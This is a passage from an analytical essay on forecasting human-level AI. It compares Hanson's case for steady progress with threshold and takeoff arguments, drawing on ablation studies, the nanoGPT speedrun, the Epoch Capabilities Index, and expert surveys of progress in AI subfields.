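The 104-year average depends on every part having its own team from the start. If the field has only enough people to work on one part at a time, the average goes back to 2,000 years, even if they are spread over all 100. A growing research workforce can therefore bring the date forward a great deal, but only to the extent that people can work on the parts separately. Yudkowsky notes that Intel doesn't hire twice as many researchers to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. He infers that the company expects most of its future gains to come from discoveries that can only be made after today's.

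AI research probably lies between the two extremes. If the 100 parts form ten stages of ten, and teams can work in parallel within a stage but must finish it before starting the next, the average wait is about 586 years.

In the parallel case, the teams finish 90 of the 100 parts after about 45 years on average. The last ten take another 59 years on average, because they are the ones that happened to go slowly. An observer who projected the earlier pace forward would have expected them within five years. Progress on AI may therefore look nearly complete for a long time.

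### When nothing works until the last part is in place

If each of the 100 parts makes AI somewhat more capable, people will see it improve throughout the 104 years. If the system works only when every part is present, human-level AI will arrive suddenly, even though each invention was small. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes intelligence in this second case as a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added." The machine would lack only that last part for an average of 20 years, and its performance would not show how close it was to working.

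The first atomic bomb was developed in roughly this way. After physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the Manhattan Project worked in parallel on enriching uranium, producing plutonium and designing a weapon that could bring the material together fast enough. These efforts produced a working bomb only in July 1945, in the first test.

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often mean something other than the jump in the strength of weapons. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's comparison is about a single nuclear pile going from almost inert to extremely reactive. The physicist Enrico Fermi built the first such pile in Chicago in 1942 from bricks of uranium and graphite. A chain reaction keeps growing only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In the final stage, Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing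 rod a few inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then leveled off. After a last pull of twelve inches, it kept rising. Each neutron now led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission to warn that smooth trends shouldn't be reassuring. The research organization METR has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially, but a smooth rise in one quantity can still have sudden results. In the comparison with a nuclear pile, the threshold is the point at which AI improves itself faster than the improvements run out. This threshold mainly matters for takeoff speed, and affects the arrival date only if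 AI crosses it before reaching human level. Hanson's assumption of a steady pace would then be wrong.

Both nuclear comparisons have important flaws. Fermi had used theory to calculate that, without the absorbing rods, the pile would cross the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, so a threshold in AI could come with less warning than Fermi had, or might not exist. The bomb depended on a newly discovered source of energy. The closest equivalent for AI may be the human brain, which proves that a machine could learn as well as people do, but not that one discovery would be enough to build such a machine.

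The biggest difference is that a bomb without a chain reaction is useless as a nuclear weapon, whereas AI systems that lack many abilities already do valuable work. AI's value is therefore unlikely to arrive all at once with the last part. A milder threshold is more plausible. If an AI can do every step of a long project but can't notice its own mistakes, a person still has to check each step, and fixing that one weakness could suddenly make the AI far more useful. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no argument for a large jump near human level convincing enough to raise the probability of one above the very low rate for technologies in general, but it leaves the question open.

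Thresholds can also make human-level AI arrive later than people would expect from how useful AI has become. An AI that can do nine tenths of human tasks doesn't count as human-level. The arrival date depends on the abilities that take longest to develop, so AI could transform many occupations decades before it reaches human level.

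## How recent gains in AI were divided among innovations

Researchers can measure what an innovation contributed to AI by removing it from a working system and seeing how much worse the system performs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models to find which advances raised algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated the total gain at about 22,000 times, without showing which innovations it came from.

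One design change accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach's group could explain, which makes progress in AI methods look much lumpier than Hanson expected. But computing budgets grew so fast in those years that even this change helped only as much as about three or four years of budget growth.

### Removing one component at a time

The group started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In a test called an ablation, they replaced one component with an older version, trained the model again and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well.

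| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing (rescaling) signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network during training | 1.67× |
| A newer way to encode word order | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, which sets how an artificial neuron responds | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for normalizing | 1.09× |
| A different schedule for the size of the training adjustments | under 1.05× |

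Most of the changes gave gains of less than 1.5×, and their combined gain was smaller than their separate gains implied. If the separate gains of four of them multiplied, reversing all four would have caused a 3.55× loss. When the group tried it, the loss was only 1.33×. The group compares reversing one change alone to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The mismatched car might run worse than a real Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

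Many modest improvements are what Hanson would predict, but these ones explain very little of a 22,000-fold gain.

### A gain that grows with scale

Before transformers, researchers built their best language models from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier word in the passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes and measured how fast their errors fell as computation, C, increased. The avoidable error fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the transformer.

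This small difference in exponents has a large effect. To match an LSTM that uses computation C, a transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its efficiency advantage therefore grows in proportion to C^0.28, so ten times as much computation nearly doubles it. At an easy target, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a harder target, which took the LSTM about 100 times as much computation, it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating further, the group estimated a gain of about 77 times at the amounts of computation used in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and 352 times at those used in 2023.

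The other gain that depended on scale came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much computation to make their models about 5.4 times as large and use only about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Engineers call this recipe Chinchilla, after the model that demonstrated it. The two recipes give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but different results for much larger models.

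### Each innovation's share

Because efficiency gains multiply, an innovation's share of the total gain is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier.

| Innovation | Multiplier at 2023 budgets | Number of doublings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
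| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The earlier formula for unequal steps divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares to give the number of equal steps that would make progress equally variable. The squared shares sum to about 0.55, so the 11 years of progress were as variable as 1.8 equal steps. For comparison, if the sizes of ten innovations followed the lognormal curve that fits citations, the largest would typically account for about a third of the total. With 100 innovations, it would account for about 9%.

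The total is far less certain than the shares. The 2023 figures come from extrapolating the experiments to more than 10,000 times as much computation. When Gundlach's group made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the results at small scale fixed, the total ranged from 485× to about 36,000×. If the other multipliers stay the same, the transformer's share ranges only from 63% to 78%. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, since researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well and nobody has put similar effort into large LSTMs.

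The group's total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000×. The gap could be due to better training data, an overestimate in the 22,000× figure, or many small innovations that nobody tested. Even if these innovations explained the whole gap, the transformer's share would still be 59%.

A better defense of Hanson's view is that the transformer was several innovations. It combined attention, the mechanism that lets a network look back at earlier words, with other ideas. Researchers had already used attention in machine translation about three years before. If five equal contributions made up the 352× gain, each would be worth about 3.2×, slightly less than Chinchilla's. The whole record would then be as lumpy as one with about seven equal steps, instead of 1.8. But if the parts gave little benefit until somebody put them together, most of the gain still arrived at once.

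Chinchilla is also an unusual innovation, since it partly corrected a mistake in Kaplan's advice from two years earlier. The group assumes that developers followed that advice before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

### Many small steps in the nanoGPT speedrun

Gains were divided very differently in the nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a network until its prediction error reaches a fixed target. The project's public record, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt*, starts at 45 minutes. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). By June 2026 the record had fallen to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as at the start, according to a post relayed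 in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026).

By March 2026, 76 successive records had made training in the speedrun 31 times as fast, so the average record made it less than 5% faster. METR's analyst, with help from an AI coding tool, sorted the records by how original or difficult their ideas were. Records with shallow or moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, which is 89% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. One of them made training 30% faster mainly by adopting a newly released software library. The other 11% of the progress came from deeper ideas, including Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun that developers later used to train large commercial models.

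The speedrun began with a transformer, so it couldn't include the largest innovation in Gundlach's study. Contestants also took many ideas from earlier research. METR attributes a 6.7× gain to ideas imported directly from papers or software, 3.0× to adapted ideas and only 1.6× to ideas invented in the speedrun. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for about 55% of the progress. The speedrun therefore measures how engineers improve an existing design, and past technologies also improved mostly through modest steps at that stage.

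Even in the NanoGPT speedrun, where progress came from many small steps, the pace was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell to three minutes by January 2025, stayed close to that until July, and then dropped by another 20% in three months.

Gundlach compared the speedrun with his group's experiments in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. He estimates that efficiency at this small scale rose about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, close to the rate the experiments imply for small models over a longer period. But for 2019 to 2023 alone, the speedrun's average rate implies a gain of 6.8×, while the experiments account for only 2.9×. He thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations. Some speedrun tricks work only on small models, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much large models gained from small changes.

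Neither study measured the effect of better training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models with every combination of seven published designs and seven collections of text, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, the newest text gave a gain of 12.0× and the newest design 3.7×, so text accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Moving from the 2019 design and text to the 2025 versions gave only about 15×, less than the 44× expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

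Patel and Han's results don't show whether the gain from training text came from a few large advances or many small ones. Developers collected far more of the web and filtered it better, and each new collection combined many such choices. Newer collections weren't always better. Models trained on one well-known collection did much worse than those trained on its predecessor, though the models were small and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text.

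### How growing computation smooths progress

AI's performance usually doesn't rise in jumps, even though Gundlach's results suggest that some ideas contribute much more than others. One reason is that developers also train each generation of models with far more computation, which grew about 4.1× a year for notable models.

The gain from an innovation can grow with scale. If nobody invented anything after the transformer, Chinchilla and mixture of experts (a method that uses only part of a network for each word), but budgets kept growing, the efficiency of these models compared with LSTMs would still rise by about 63% a year. Their efficiency compared with ordinary transformers, which use the whole network for every word, wouldn't rise at all. A graph of the first comparison would look like steady invention even though nothing new was being invented. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver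 of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from scaling up a few ideas.

Computation also improves performance directly, so even a large idea accounts for a modest share of total progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the amount of computation used grew about ten-million-fold over a decade. When this is combined with an algorithmic gain of 3,360×, the transformer's 352× accounts for only about a quarter of all progress on a logarithmic scale.

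Dividing the logarithm of an idea's multiplier by the logarithm of 4.1 gives the number of years of growing budgets that the idea was worth:

| Innovation | Multiplier | Years of growth at 4.1× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, at 2017 budgets | 77× | 3.1 |
| Transformer, at 2023 budgets | 352× | 4.2 |
| Chinchilla | 3.7× | 0.9 |

An idea would have to improve efficiency nearly two-trillion-fold to match 20 years of growth at this rate. Nothing in the record comes close. So even if Hanson is wrong about how evenly the gains are divided among innovations in AI, he can still be right that no single innovation is likely to bring human-level AI decades early.

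This conclusion depends on budgets continuing to grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, improves hardware efficiency by only 32× in a decade. If budgets grew no faster than that, a 77× gain from one idea would equal 12.5 years of growth, enough to count as a jump on AI Impacts' ten-year measure. A slowdown in spending would therefore make progress slower on average and more uneven.

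It also depends on whether computation can replace the missing idea. If an older method stops improving at some level, no amount of computation lets it match a better one. Gundlach's group notes that the better method's advantage then can't be expressed as a finite amount of computation. Byrnes thinks today's systems are in this position. If he is right, growing budgets would do little to make up for the missing idea.

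Even the growth of computing budgets depends partly on ideas. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design mattered less for saving computation than for making it possible to use more. As networks get bigger, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and researchers had to solve these problems before anyone could use more computation. Some of the smooth progress that appears to come from computation may therefore come from many small technical fixes.

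### Reasoning models and the capability index

Measures of training efficiency leave out much of the recent progress in what AI can do. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after the period that Gundlach's group studied. The full o1 model followed in December. These models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its table of models shows which ones set records. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, a rise of 35.5 points.

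| Period | Record at start and end | Rise | Share of total rise | New records | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 126.2 to 130.0 | 3.8 | 11% | 4 | 1.0 |
| June to December 2024 | 130.0 to 142.7 | 12.7 | 36% | 2 | 6.3 |
| December 2024 to April 2026 | 142.7 to 161.7 | 19.0 | 54% | 10 | 1.9 |

The two largest steps accounted for more than a third of the rise. They came within six months, about a sixth of the period, from models that used the same new method. The third-largest step was 3.2 points. By the same calculation as before, the rise was as concentrated across its 16 steps as if it had come in about ten equal ones.

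Only part of the 12.7 points came from reasoning. The best model without it reached 135.2 in December 2024, so reasoning put o1 7.5 points ahead. That lead is 21% of the rise since GPT-4.

The step was also small measured in years. Before the summer of 2024, the record had been rising by about three points a year. At that pace, 12.7 points would have taken 4.2 years instead of half a year, so the jump was about 3.7 years ahead of trend. At six points a year, Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning, the jump was 1.6 years ahead. Both figures are well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The step may have had a larger effect on the pace of progress, because the record has since risen at more than twice that rate.

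Late 2024's share of the rise depends heavily on the starting point. The best model before GPT-4 in Epoch AI's table, Meta's LLaMA-65B, came out three weeks earlier and scored 109.7. Starting from it instead of GPT-4 adds a step of 16.5 points, more than the whole rise of late 2024, and cuts that period's share from 36% to 24%. But the table omits OpenAI's own models from before GPT-4, so it exaggerates this step. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, which alone would put the 36% figure anywhere between 31% and 40%.

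The amount of ability that a point on the index represents also varies. Epoch AI explains that most tests become too easy within one to three years, so the index has to link old tests to new ones. Reasoning helps most with problems in mathematics and programming, so a different mix of tests might show a smaller step. No score on the index marks human-level AI.

The index records releases, while Hanson's premise is about innovations. A company may release a year's worth of small improvements together, or spread one large idea over several models. A new model may also do better because it is larger than the last one or takes longer to answer. So the index shows how steadily users received better AI, but gives only a rough idea of how large the innovations behind it were.

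### AlphaGo Zero and two lumps in a row

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in 2017 and 2018 about what a single large advance proves. AlphaGo Zero used no human games but became stronger than the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had learned from them. Yudkowsky stressed that this happened quickly and didn't require an AI that improves its own design. He thought it looked nothing like what Hanson's view would predict.

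Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the whole distribution of sizes, but that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

How much one large advance should change someone's view depends on the hypotheses being compared. Suppose advances as large as AlphaGo Zero come once every 20 years if AI is like other fields, and once every five years if it is unusually lumpy. The chance of at least one in five years is then 22% if AI is like other fields and 63% if it is lumpy. Someone who initially gave the lumpy hypothesis a 10% chance should raise that to about 24% after seeing one such advance in that period, or about 53% after seeing two. So Hanson was right that a second advance would matter much more, but "not much" understates the effect of the first unless the evidence for his view was already very strong.

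He didn't say how large a lump had to be, or how close together two lumps had to come. The best candidate for a second lump is the transformer, which appeared in the same year as AlphaGo Zero. Nobody could have measured its full advantage then, because most of it appears only with large amounts of computation. Reasoning models are another candidate. Gundlach's group cites an estimate that they were equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, though they also cost much more to run. That multiplier is larger than Chinchilla's and much smaller than the transformer's.

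The two large steps on the capability index, by o1-mini and then o1, came one right after the other. But the same company made both, three months apart and with the same method, so they are better counted as one advance than as two independent ones.

AI has met Hanson's standard, if the standard is read fairly loosely. A few ideas have contributed more of the progress in language models than he expected, and people who share his view should now consider it more likely that AI is lumpier than other fields. There is still little evidence about the largest innovations, one of which accounts for 72% of the measured gain.

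The effect on the arrival date is much smaller. Calculated from computing budgets, the transformer was worth three to four years of progress and reasoning models about 1.6. If progress toward human-level AI follows the same measure, someone who expected it in a century and then learned of both innovations would expect it less than six years sooner. A single innovation would have to be far larger than either to bring human-level AI within the next few years, unless most of the necessary progress has already been made.

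## How the estimate of centuries was reached

Whether most of the necessary progress has already happened depends on the distance to human-level AI and the pace of progress toward it. Hanson estimated distance and pace together by asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come. His calculation did not use the size of innovations.

### Twenty years of progress in one subfield

In 2012 Hanson went to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a field he had worked in two decades earlier. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years. The few other veterans he asked at the conference roughly agreed,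 and they hadn't noticed any acceleration.

Over the next five years he asked experts he met at talks and workshops the same question: how far had their subfield come in twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities? He wanted them to judge the subfield as people had understood it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. About 15 people answered, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their replies.

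| Subfield | Year of answer | Distance covered in twenty years | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in AI (several people) | 2012 | 5–10% | none |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | none |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | none |
| Computer-assisted training | 2013 | under 1% | no answer |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | no answer |
| Constraint satisfaction | 2013 and 2016 | past human level at the start | no answer |
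| Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | faster |
| Early human vision | 2014 | 5% | slower |
| Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | slower |
| No particular subfield | 2015 | 5% | no answer |
| Analysis of big data | 2015 | 5% | faster in the last 2–3 years |
| Language | 2016 | 10% | faster in the last five years |
| Robotics | 2016 | 5% | faster in the last five years |
| Explanations people can understand | 2017 | under 0.5% | no answer |

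If 5% of the distance takes twenty years, all of it takes 400 years at the same rate, so 380 remain. If 10% takes twenty years, 180 remain. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), a book review for *Reason* magazine, Hanson estimated that many subfields would take two to four centuries on average to reach human level. He thought a broadly capable AI would take even longer, because it probably needs human-level ability in most subfields.

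Nobody surveyed in 2012 said progress was accelerating, but the last three people who commented on the pace, in 2015 and 2016, all said it had picked up in the previous two to five years, when deep learning was spreading through the field. Three people are too few to prove much, but if the pace did change, a survey conducted mostly before then is a poor guide to later progress.

The estimate also depends on the choice of a twenty-year window. Hanson noted that over thirty years his own area had arguably slowed down, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probability in AI had been such a big advance. Had the window started a few years before 1992, it would have included the book and given a faster average pace. Rare large advances can therefore change the estimate, depending on whether they fall inside the window.

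### A larger survey gave a much earlier date

Hanson admitted in 2015 that his small sample might be misleading, and he asked for bigger and more systematic surveys. AI Impacts ran one the next year, asking machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the gap between the area's state when they started and roughly human-level ability had since closed.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from both sets of answers. For each person, it divides the years worked by the fraction of the way to human-level AI (HLAI) covered in that time to get the total time. It then subtracts the years worked and adds the remaining years to 2020.

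| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |

The figure of 372 years is counted from 2020 and follows from an answer of 5% given in 2012. These dates assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It could come sooner if a few subfields are enough, or later if it needs nearly all of them or some that don't exist yet.

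When Bergal worked on the comparison in early 2020, Hanson suggested that experience explained the gap, since he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Restricting the 2016 survey in the same way left eight respondents and raised its median from 36 years to 142, which is still far short of 372. The eight respondents' median corresponds to covering about 12% of the distance in twenty years, compared with 5% in Hanson's survey.

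Some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of subfields. The 2016 survey included only machine-learning researchers, so it had nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, where progress may have been slower. Some of the difference may also be chance, since the median of eight answers lies between the fourth and the fifth, and asking a couple of different veterans could have moved it by decades.

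### What a rising pace does to the date

Two thirds of the researchers in the 2016 survey said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Extrapolating at a constant pace leaves out any acceleration, and the estimated date is very sensitive to it.

Suppose the pace has been growing by a fraction g every year and keeps doing so, and that a field covered a fraction f of the distance in the last twenty years. If today's pace is r, the last twenty years brought progress of r(1 − e^(−20g))/g, and the next T years will bring r(e^(gT) − 1)/g. The remaining distance is (1 − f)/f times what the last twenty years covered, which is 19 times if f is 5%. Setting the future progress equal to the remaining distance gives

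T = ln[1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (1 − e^(−20g))]/g

| Growth in pace per year | Progress in the second of the last two decades, compared with the first | Years left if 1% covered | Years left if 5% covered | Years left if 10% covered | Years left if 20% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | the same | 1,980 | 380 | 180 | 80 |
| 2% | 22% more | 176 | 99 | 69 | 42 |
| 5% | 65% more | 83 | 51 | 38 | 25 |
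| 10% | 2.7 times as much | 45 | 29 | 22 | 15 |

If the rate of progress grew by 2% a year, the estimate would fall from 380 years to 99. At that rate of growth, the second decade of a researcher's career would bring only 22% more progress than the first. It's hard to believe anyone could detect such a difference from memory in a subject with no agreed unit of progress. So "no noticeable acceleration" is compatible with a wait of either about one century or about four.

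Disagreements about distance also matter less if the pace grows. At a constant pace, answers of 1% and 20% from two experts imply arrival dates 1,900 years apart, but the gap is only 58 years if the pace grows by 5% a year.

The calculation is just as sensitive to a slowdown. If the pace falls by more than about a quarter of a percent every year from then on, a field that covered 5% of the distance in the last twenty years never reaches human level, because its future progress adds up to less than the remaining distance. In 2015, Hanson expected some slowdown because gains in computer hardware had been slowing, and he thought gains in software would slow with them.

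The formula also does not show that growth can last. In the 5% column, the pace when human-level AI arrives would be about 7 times today's with 2% growth, 13 times with 5% and 17 times with 10%. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an essay against the idea of runaway self-improvement, argues that useful discoveries eventually become harder to make in every research field, which is a reasonable general expectation. But its claim that AI was nowhere near doing research by itself relied partly on systems that struggled with cosmetic changes to software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports AI doing software work on a far larger scale.

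Hanson's most recent estimate appears to be about 2150, which he gave in an undated reply to Return, though the podcast The Cognitive Revolution labels part of an interview with him "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years." A survey answer of 5% in 2012 leads to 2150 if the pace of progress grows by a little over 1% a year. Hanson may have reached the date differently, because he also told Return that brain emulations were slightly more likely than language models to be the first human-level AI, and his survey didn't cover emulation.

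### Whether experience makes a better judge

Hanson gives a psychological reason to trust veterans' reports about their subfields over anyone's direct forecast. He told AI Impacts that when people think about something distant and abstract, such as AI in general, they rely on simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, someone can be confident of having a happy marriage one day and still doubt whether their current relationship will last another week. But a researcher who has studied the same problems for twenty years knows which remain unsolved.

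The 2016 survey gives this argument mixed support. People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a median wait of 32 years, while those who answered for narrow subfields implied 44. Machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do, so the broader question seems to have made people more optimistic, though only by 12 years. But the survey also asked directly when human-level machine intelligence would be as likely as not, and the median answer was 2056, the same year implied by the reports of progress. For the full sample, then, Hanson's preferred question didn't give a later date than the one he distrusts, and most of the difference in estimates came from who answered.

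AI Impacts suggests two reasons why veterans' answers imply longer waits. Most progress may be recent, so a veteran's average includes many slow years, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The rising-pace model shows how much the first reason could explain. If the pace grows by 10% a year, and two researchers judge the distances perfectly but extrapolate at a constant pace, one with 25 years in the field will imply a wait about 2.1 times as long as one with five. Counted from 2016, when the researchers answered, the actual implied waits were about 146 years for veterans and 28 years for those with under ten years in the field, a ratio of 5.2. A rising pace could therefore account for a substantial part of the gap, but newcomers probably also overrated recent progress or worked in faster-moving subfields.

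If the pace is rising, long experience is a disadvantage in this kind of forecast. Suppose the pace has been growing by 5% a year and human-level AI is 51 years away. Using the constant-pace method, a researcher who looks back over twenty years would estimate 380 years, and one who looks back over five would estimate 271. Experience helps people judge what remains to be done, but looking back further makes them average in a pace that may no longer apply.

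Language offers a partial check on the veterans' estimates. Claire Cardie told Hanson in 2013 that natural language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years, which leaves 80 years at a constant pace. In 2016 Henry Kautz said 10% for language, which leaves 180, though he had noticed acceleration. At Cardie's pace, the next ten years should have covered another tenth of the distance. In that time, language models came to handle most of what researchers in the early 1990s would have counted as the subject, which is hard to describe as a tenth. Language may have been an exception, and its progress doesn't imply the same for robotic grasping. But Cardie's figure was the fastest reported for any subfield still short of human level, so the assumption of a constant pace failed even where that pace was fastest.

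### Where a constant pace leads

AI researchers had roughly a thousand times as much computing power in 2012 as in 1992. If that growth helped to produce the 5%, then continuing at the same pace for 372 years also means continuing the growth in computing power. A thousandfold increase every twenty years would multiply computing power by 1000^(372/20), or about 10^56, over that period.

A more careful version separates prices from budgets. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, it falls by a factor of about 10^48 in 372 years. If the world economy keeps growing by 3.5% a year and AI's share of it stays the same, budgets grow by a factor of more than 10^5. Together, these changes multiply the computation available for one training run by about 10^53. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, so a training run in 2392 would use about 10^76.

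That is far more computation than evolution needed to produce human beings. It even exceeds what ordinary computers could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Since evolution managed with so much less, engineers are very unlikely to need that much. This suggests that equal increases in computing power bring much more progress toward human-level AI near the end than at the start.

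Compound interest shows how this could happen. A dollar that grows by 10% a year becomes $100,000 after about 121 years, a tenth of the way to a million. At that average pace, the remaining $900,000 would take another 1,087 years, but with compounding it takes 24. Measured in doublings, the dollar is five sixths of the way there at year 121, and extrapolating from that fraction gives the right date. Hanson's experts gave percentages without saying what they were percentages of, so nobody knows whether dividing twenty years by them makes sense.

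The argument is very strong against the 372-year figure and weaker against the others. The same calculation for 142 years gives a training run of about 10^43 operations, which is enormous but not obviously absurd. The estimates of a few decades, even the 36-year one, could instead be too short if the pace of progress depends on how fast training runs grow. The largest runs were growing about tenfold a year when deep learning advanced fastest, and nobody could keep that up for 30 years.

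One could also deny that a lack of computing power is holding AI back. If researchers wouldn't know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computation, the absurd total in 2392 doesn't matter, because most of it would go unused. But then the date depends on ideas, and the steady reports of 5% are little help in predicting it unless ideas keep coming at a steady rate for centuries.

### Exponential computing and steady automation

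Hanson has his own explanation of why exponential growth in computing might produce only steady progress. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* quotes him saying that growing computing power means "moving through that log normal distribution in a linear manner", but doesn't give a source. He set out the idea in his blog post *Lognormal Jobs*.

Suppose each job needs a certain amount of computing power before a machine can take it over, and that these amounts follow a lognormal distribution. When computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so machines move along the bell curve of the logarithms at a constant speed. If μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, and the logarithm of available computing power is a + bt in year t, then

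share of jobs automated = Φ((a + bt − μ)/s)

In the middle of the curve this share rises by nearly the same amount each year, and Hanson thinks that is roughly what has happened. He pointed out in 2015 that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while machines displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that jobs vary greatly in the computing they need. In *Automation As Colonization Wave* (2019), he added that the features predicting which jobs become more automated hadn't noticeably changed in twenty years. Those data end before language models came into wide use.

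A straight-line projection can mislead because the curve is straight only in the middle. A writer at Econlib, an economics website, replied to Hanson that a long S-curve can look straight for quite a while near the bottom. Suppose automation moves one standard deviation along the bell curve every 50 years. The share of jobs automated then rises from 0.1% to 2.3% in one 50-year period, to 16% in the next and to 50% in the one after that. An observer at 2.3% who projected the last 50 years forward in a straight line would expect half of all jobs to be automated in about 1,100 years, when it would actually take 100.

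The top of the curve supports Hanson's estimate. Going from automating 50% of jobs to 98% takes another 100 years, and human-level AI has to do nearly every task, so the last few difficult tasks determine when it arrives.

Jobs might also cluster at the difficult end, as one commenter on *Lognormal Jobs* expected if harder jobs tend to be more valuable. The reply was that real jobs vary widely in what they require, and that there is no clear reason for many of them to be right at the limit of human ability. If many are, a long period of steady automation would end in a sudden burst.

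The lognormal model can justify a steady pace, but a pace as slow as 5% in twenty years is hard to justify. If a thousandfold increase in computing covers 5% of the distance, the whole distance requires an increase by a factor of about 10^60. Yet a human brain can learn any of these jobs, so with the right software none of them should need much more computing than a brain. The range would have to come from the difficulty of finding the software, and there is no obvious reason that difficulty should be lognormal.

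Extrapolating automation has a similar problem. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Ege Erdil said that AI has automated only a very small part of the economy, so projecting that share forward, as Hanson likes to do, gives an estimate of centuries. Although Erdil was defending a forecast of about 30 years for remote work against a host who thought it too slow, he didn't think this trend, or the fast trends that lead other people to 2027 or 2030, could establish the date.

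### The pace in 2026

Researchers now measure the pace of AI directly instead of asking veterans to remember it. METR rates a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

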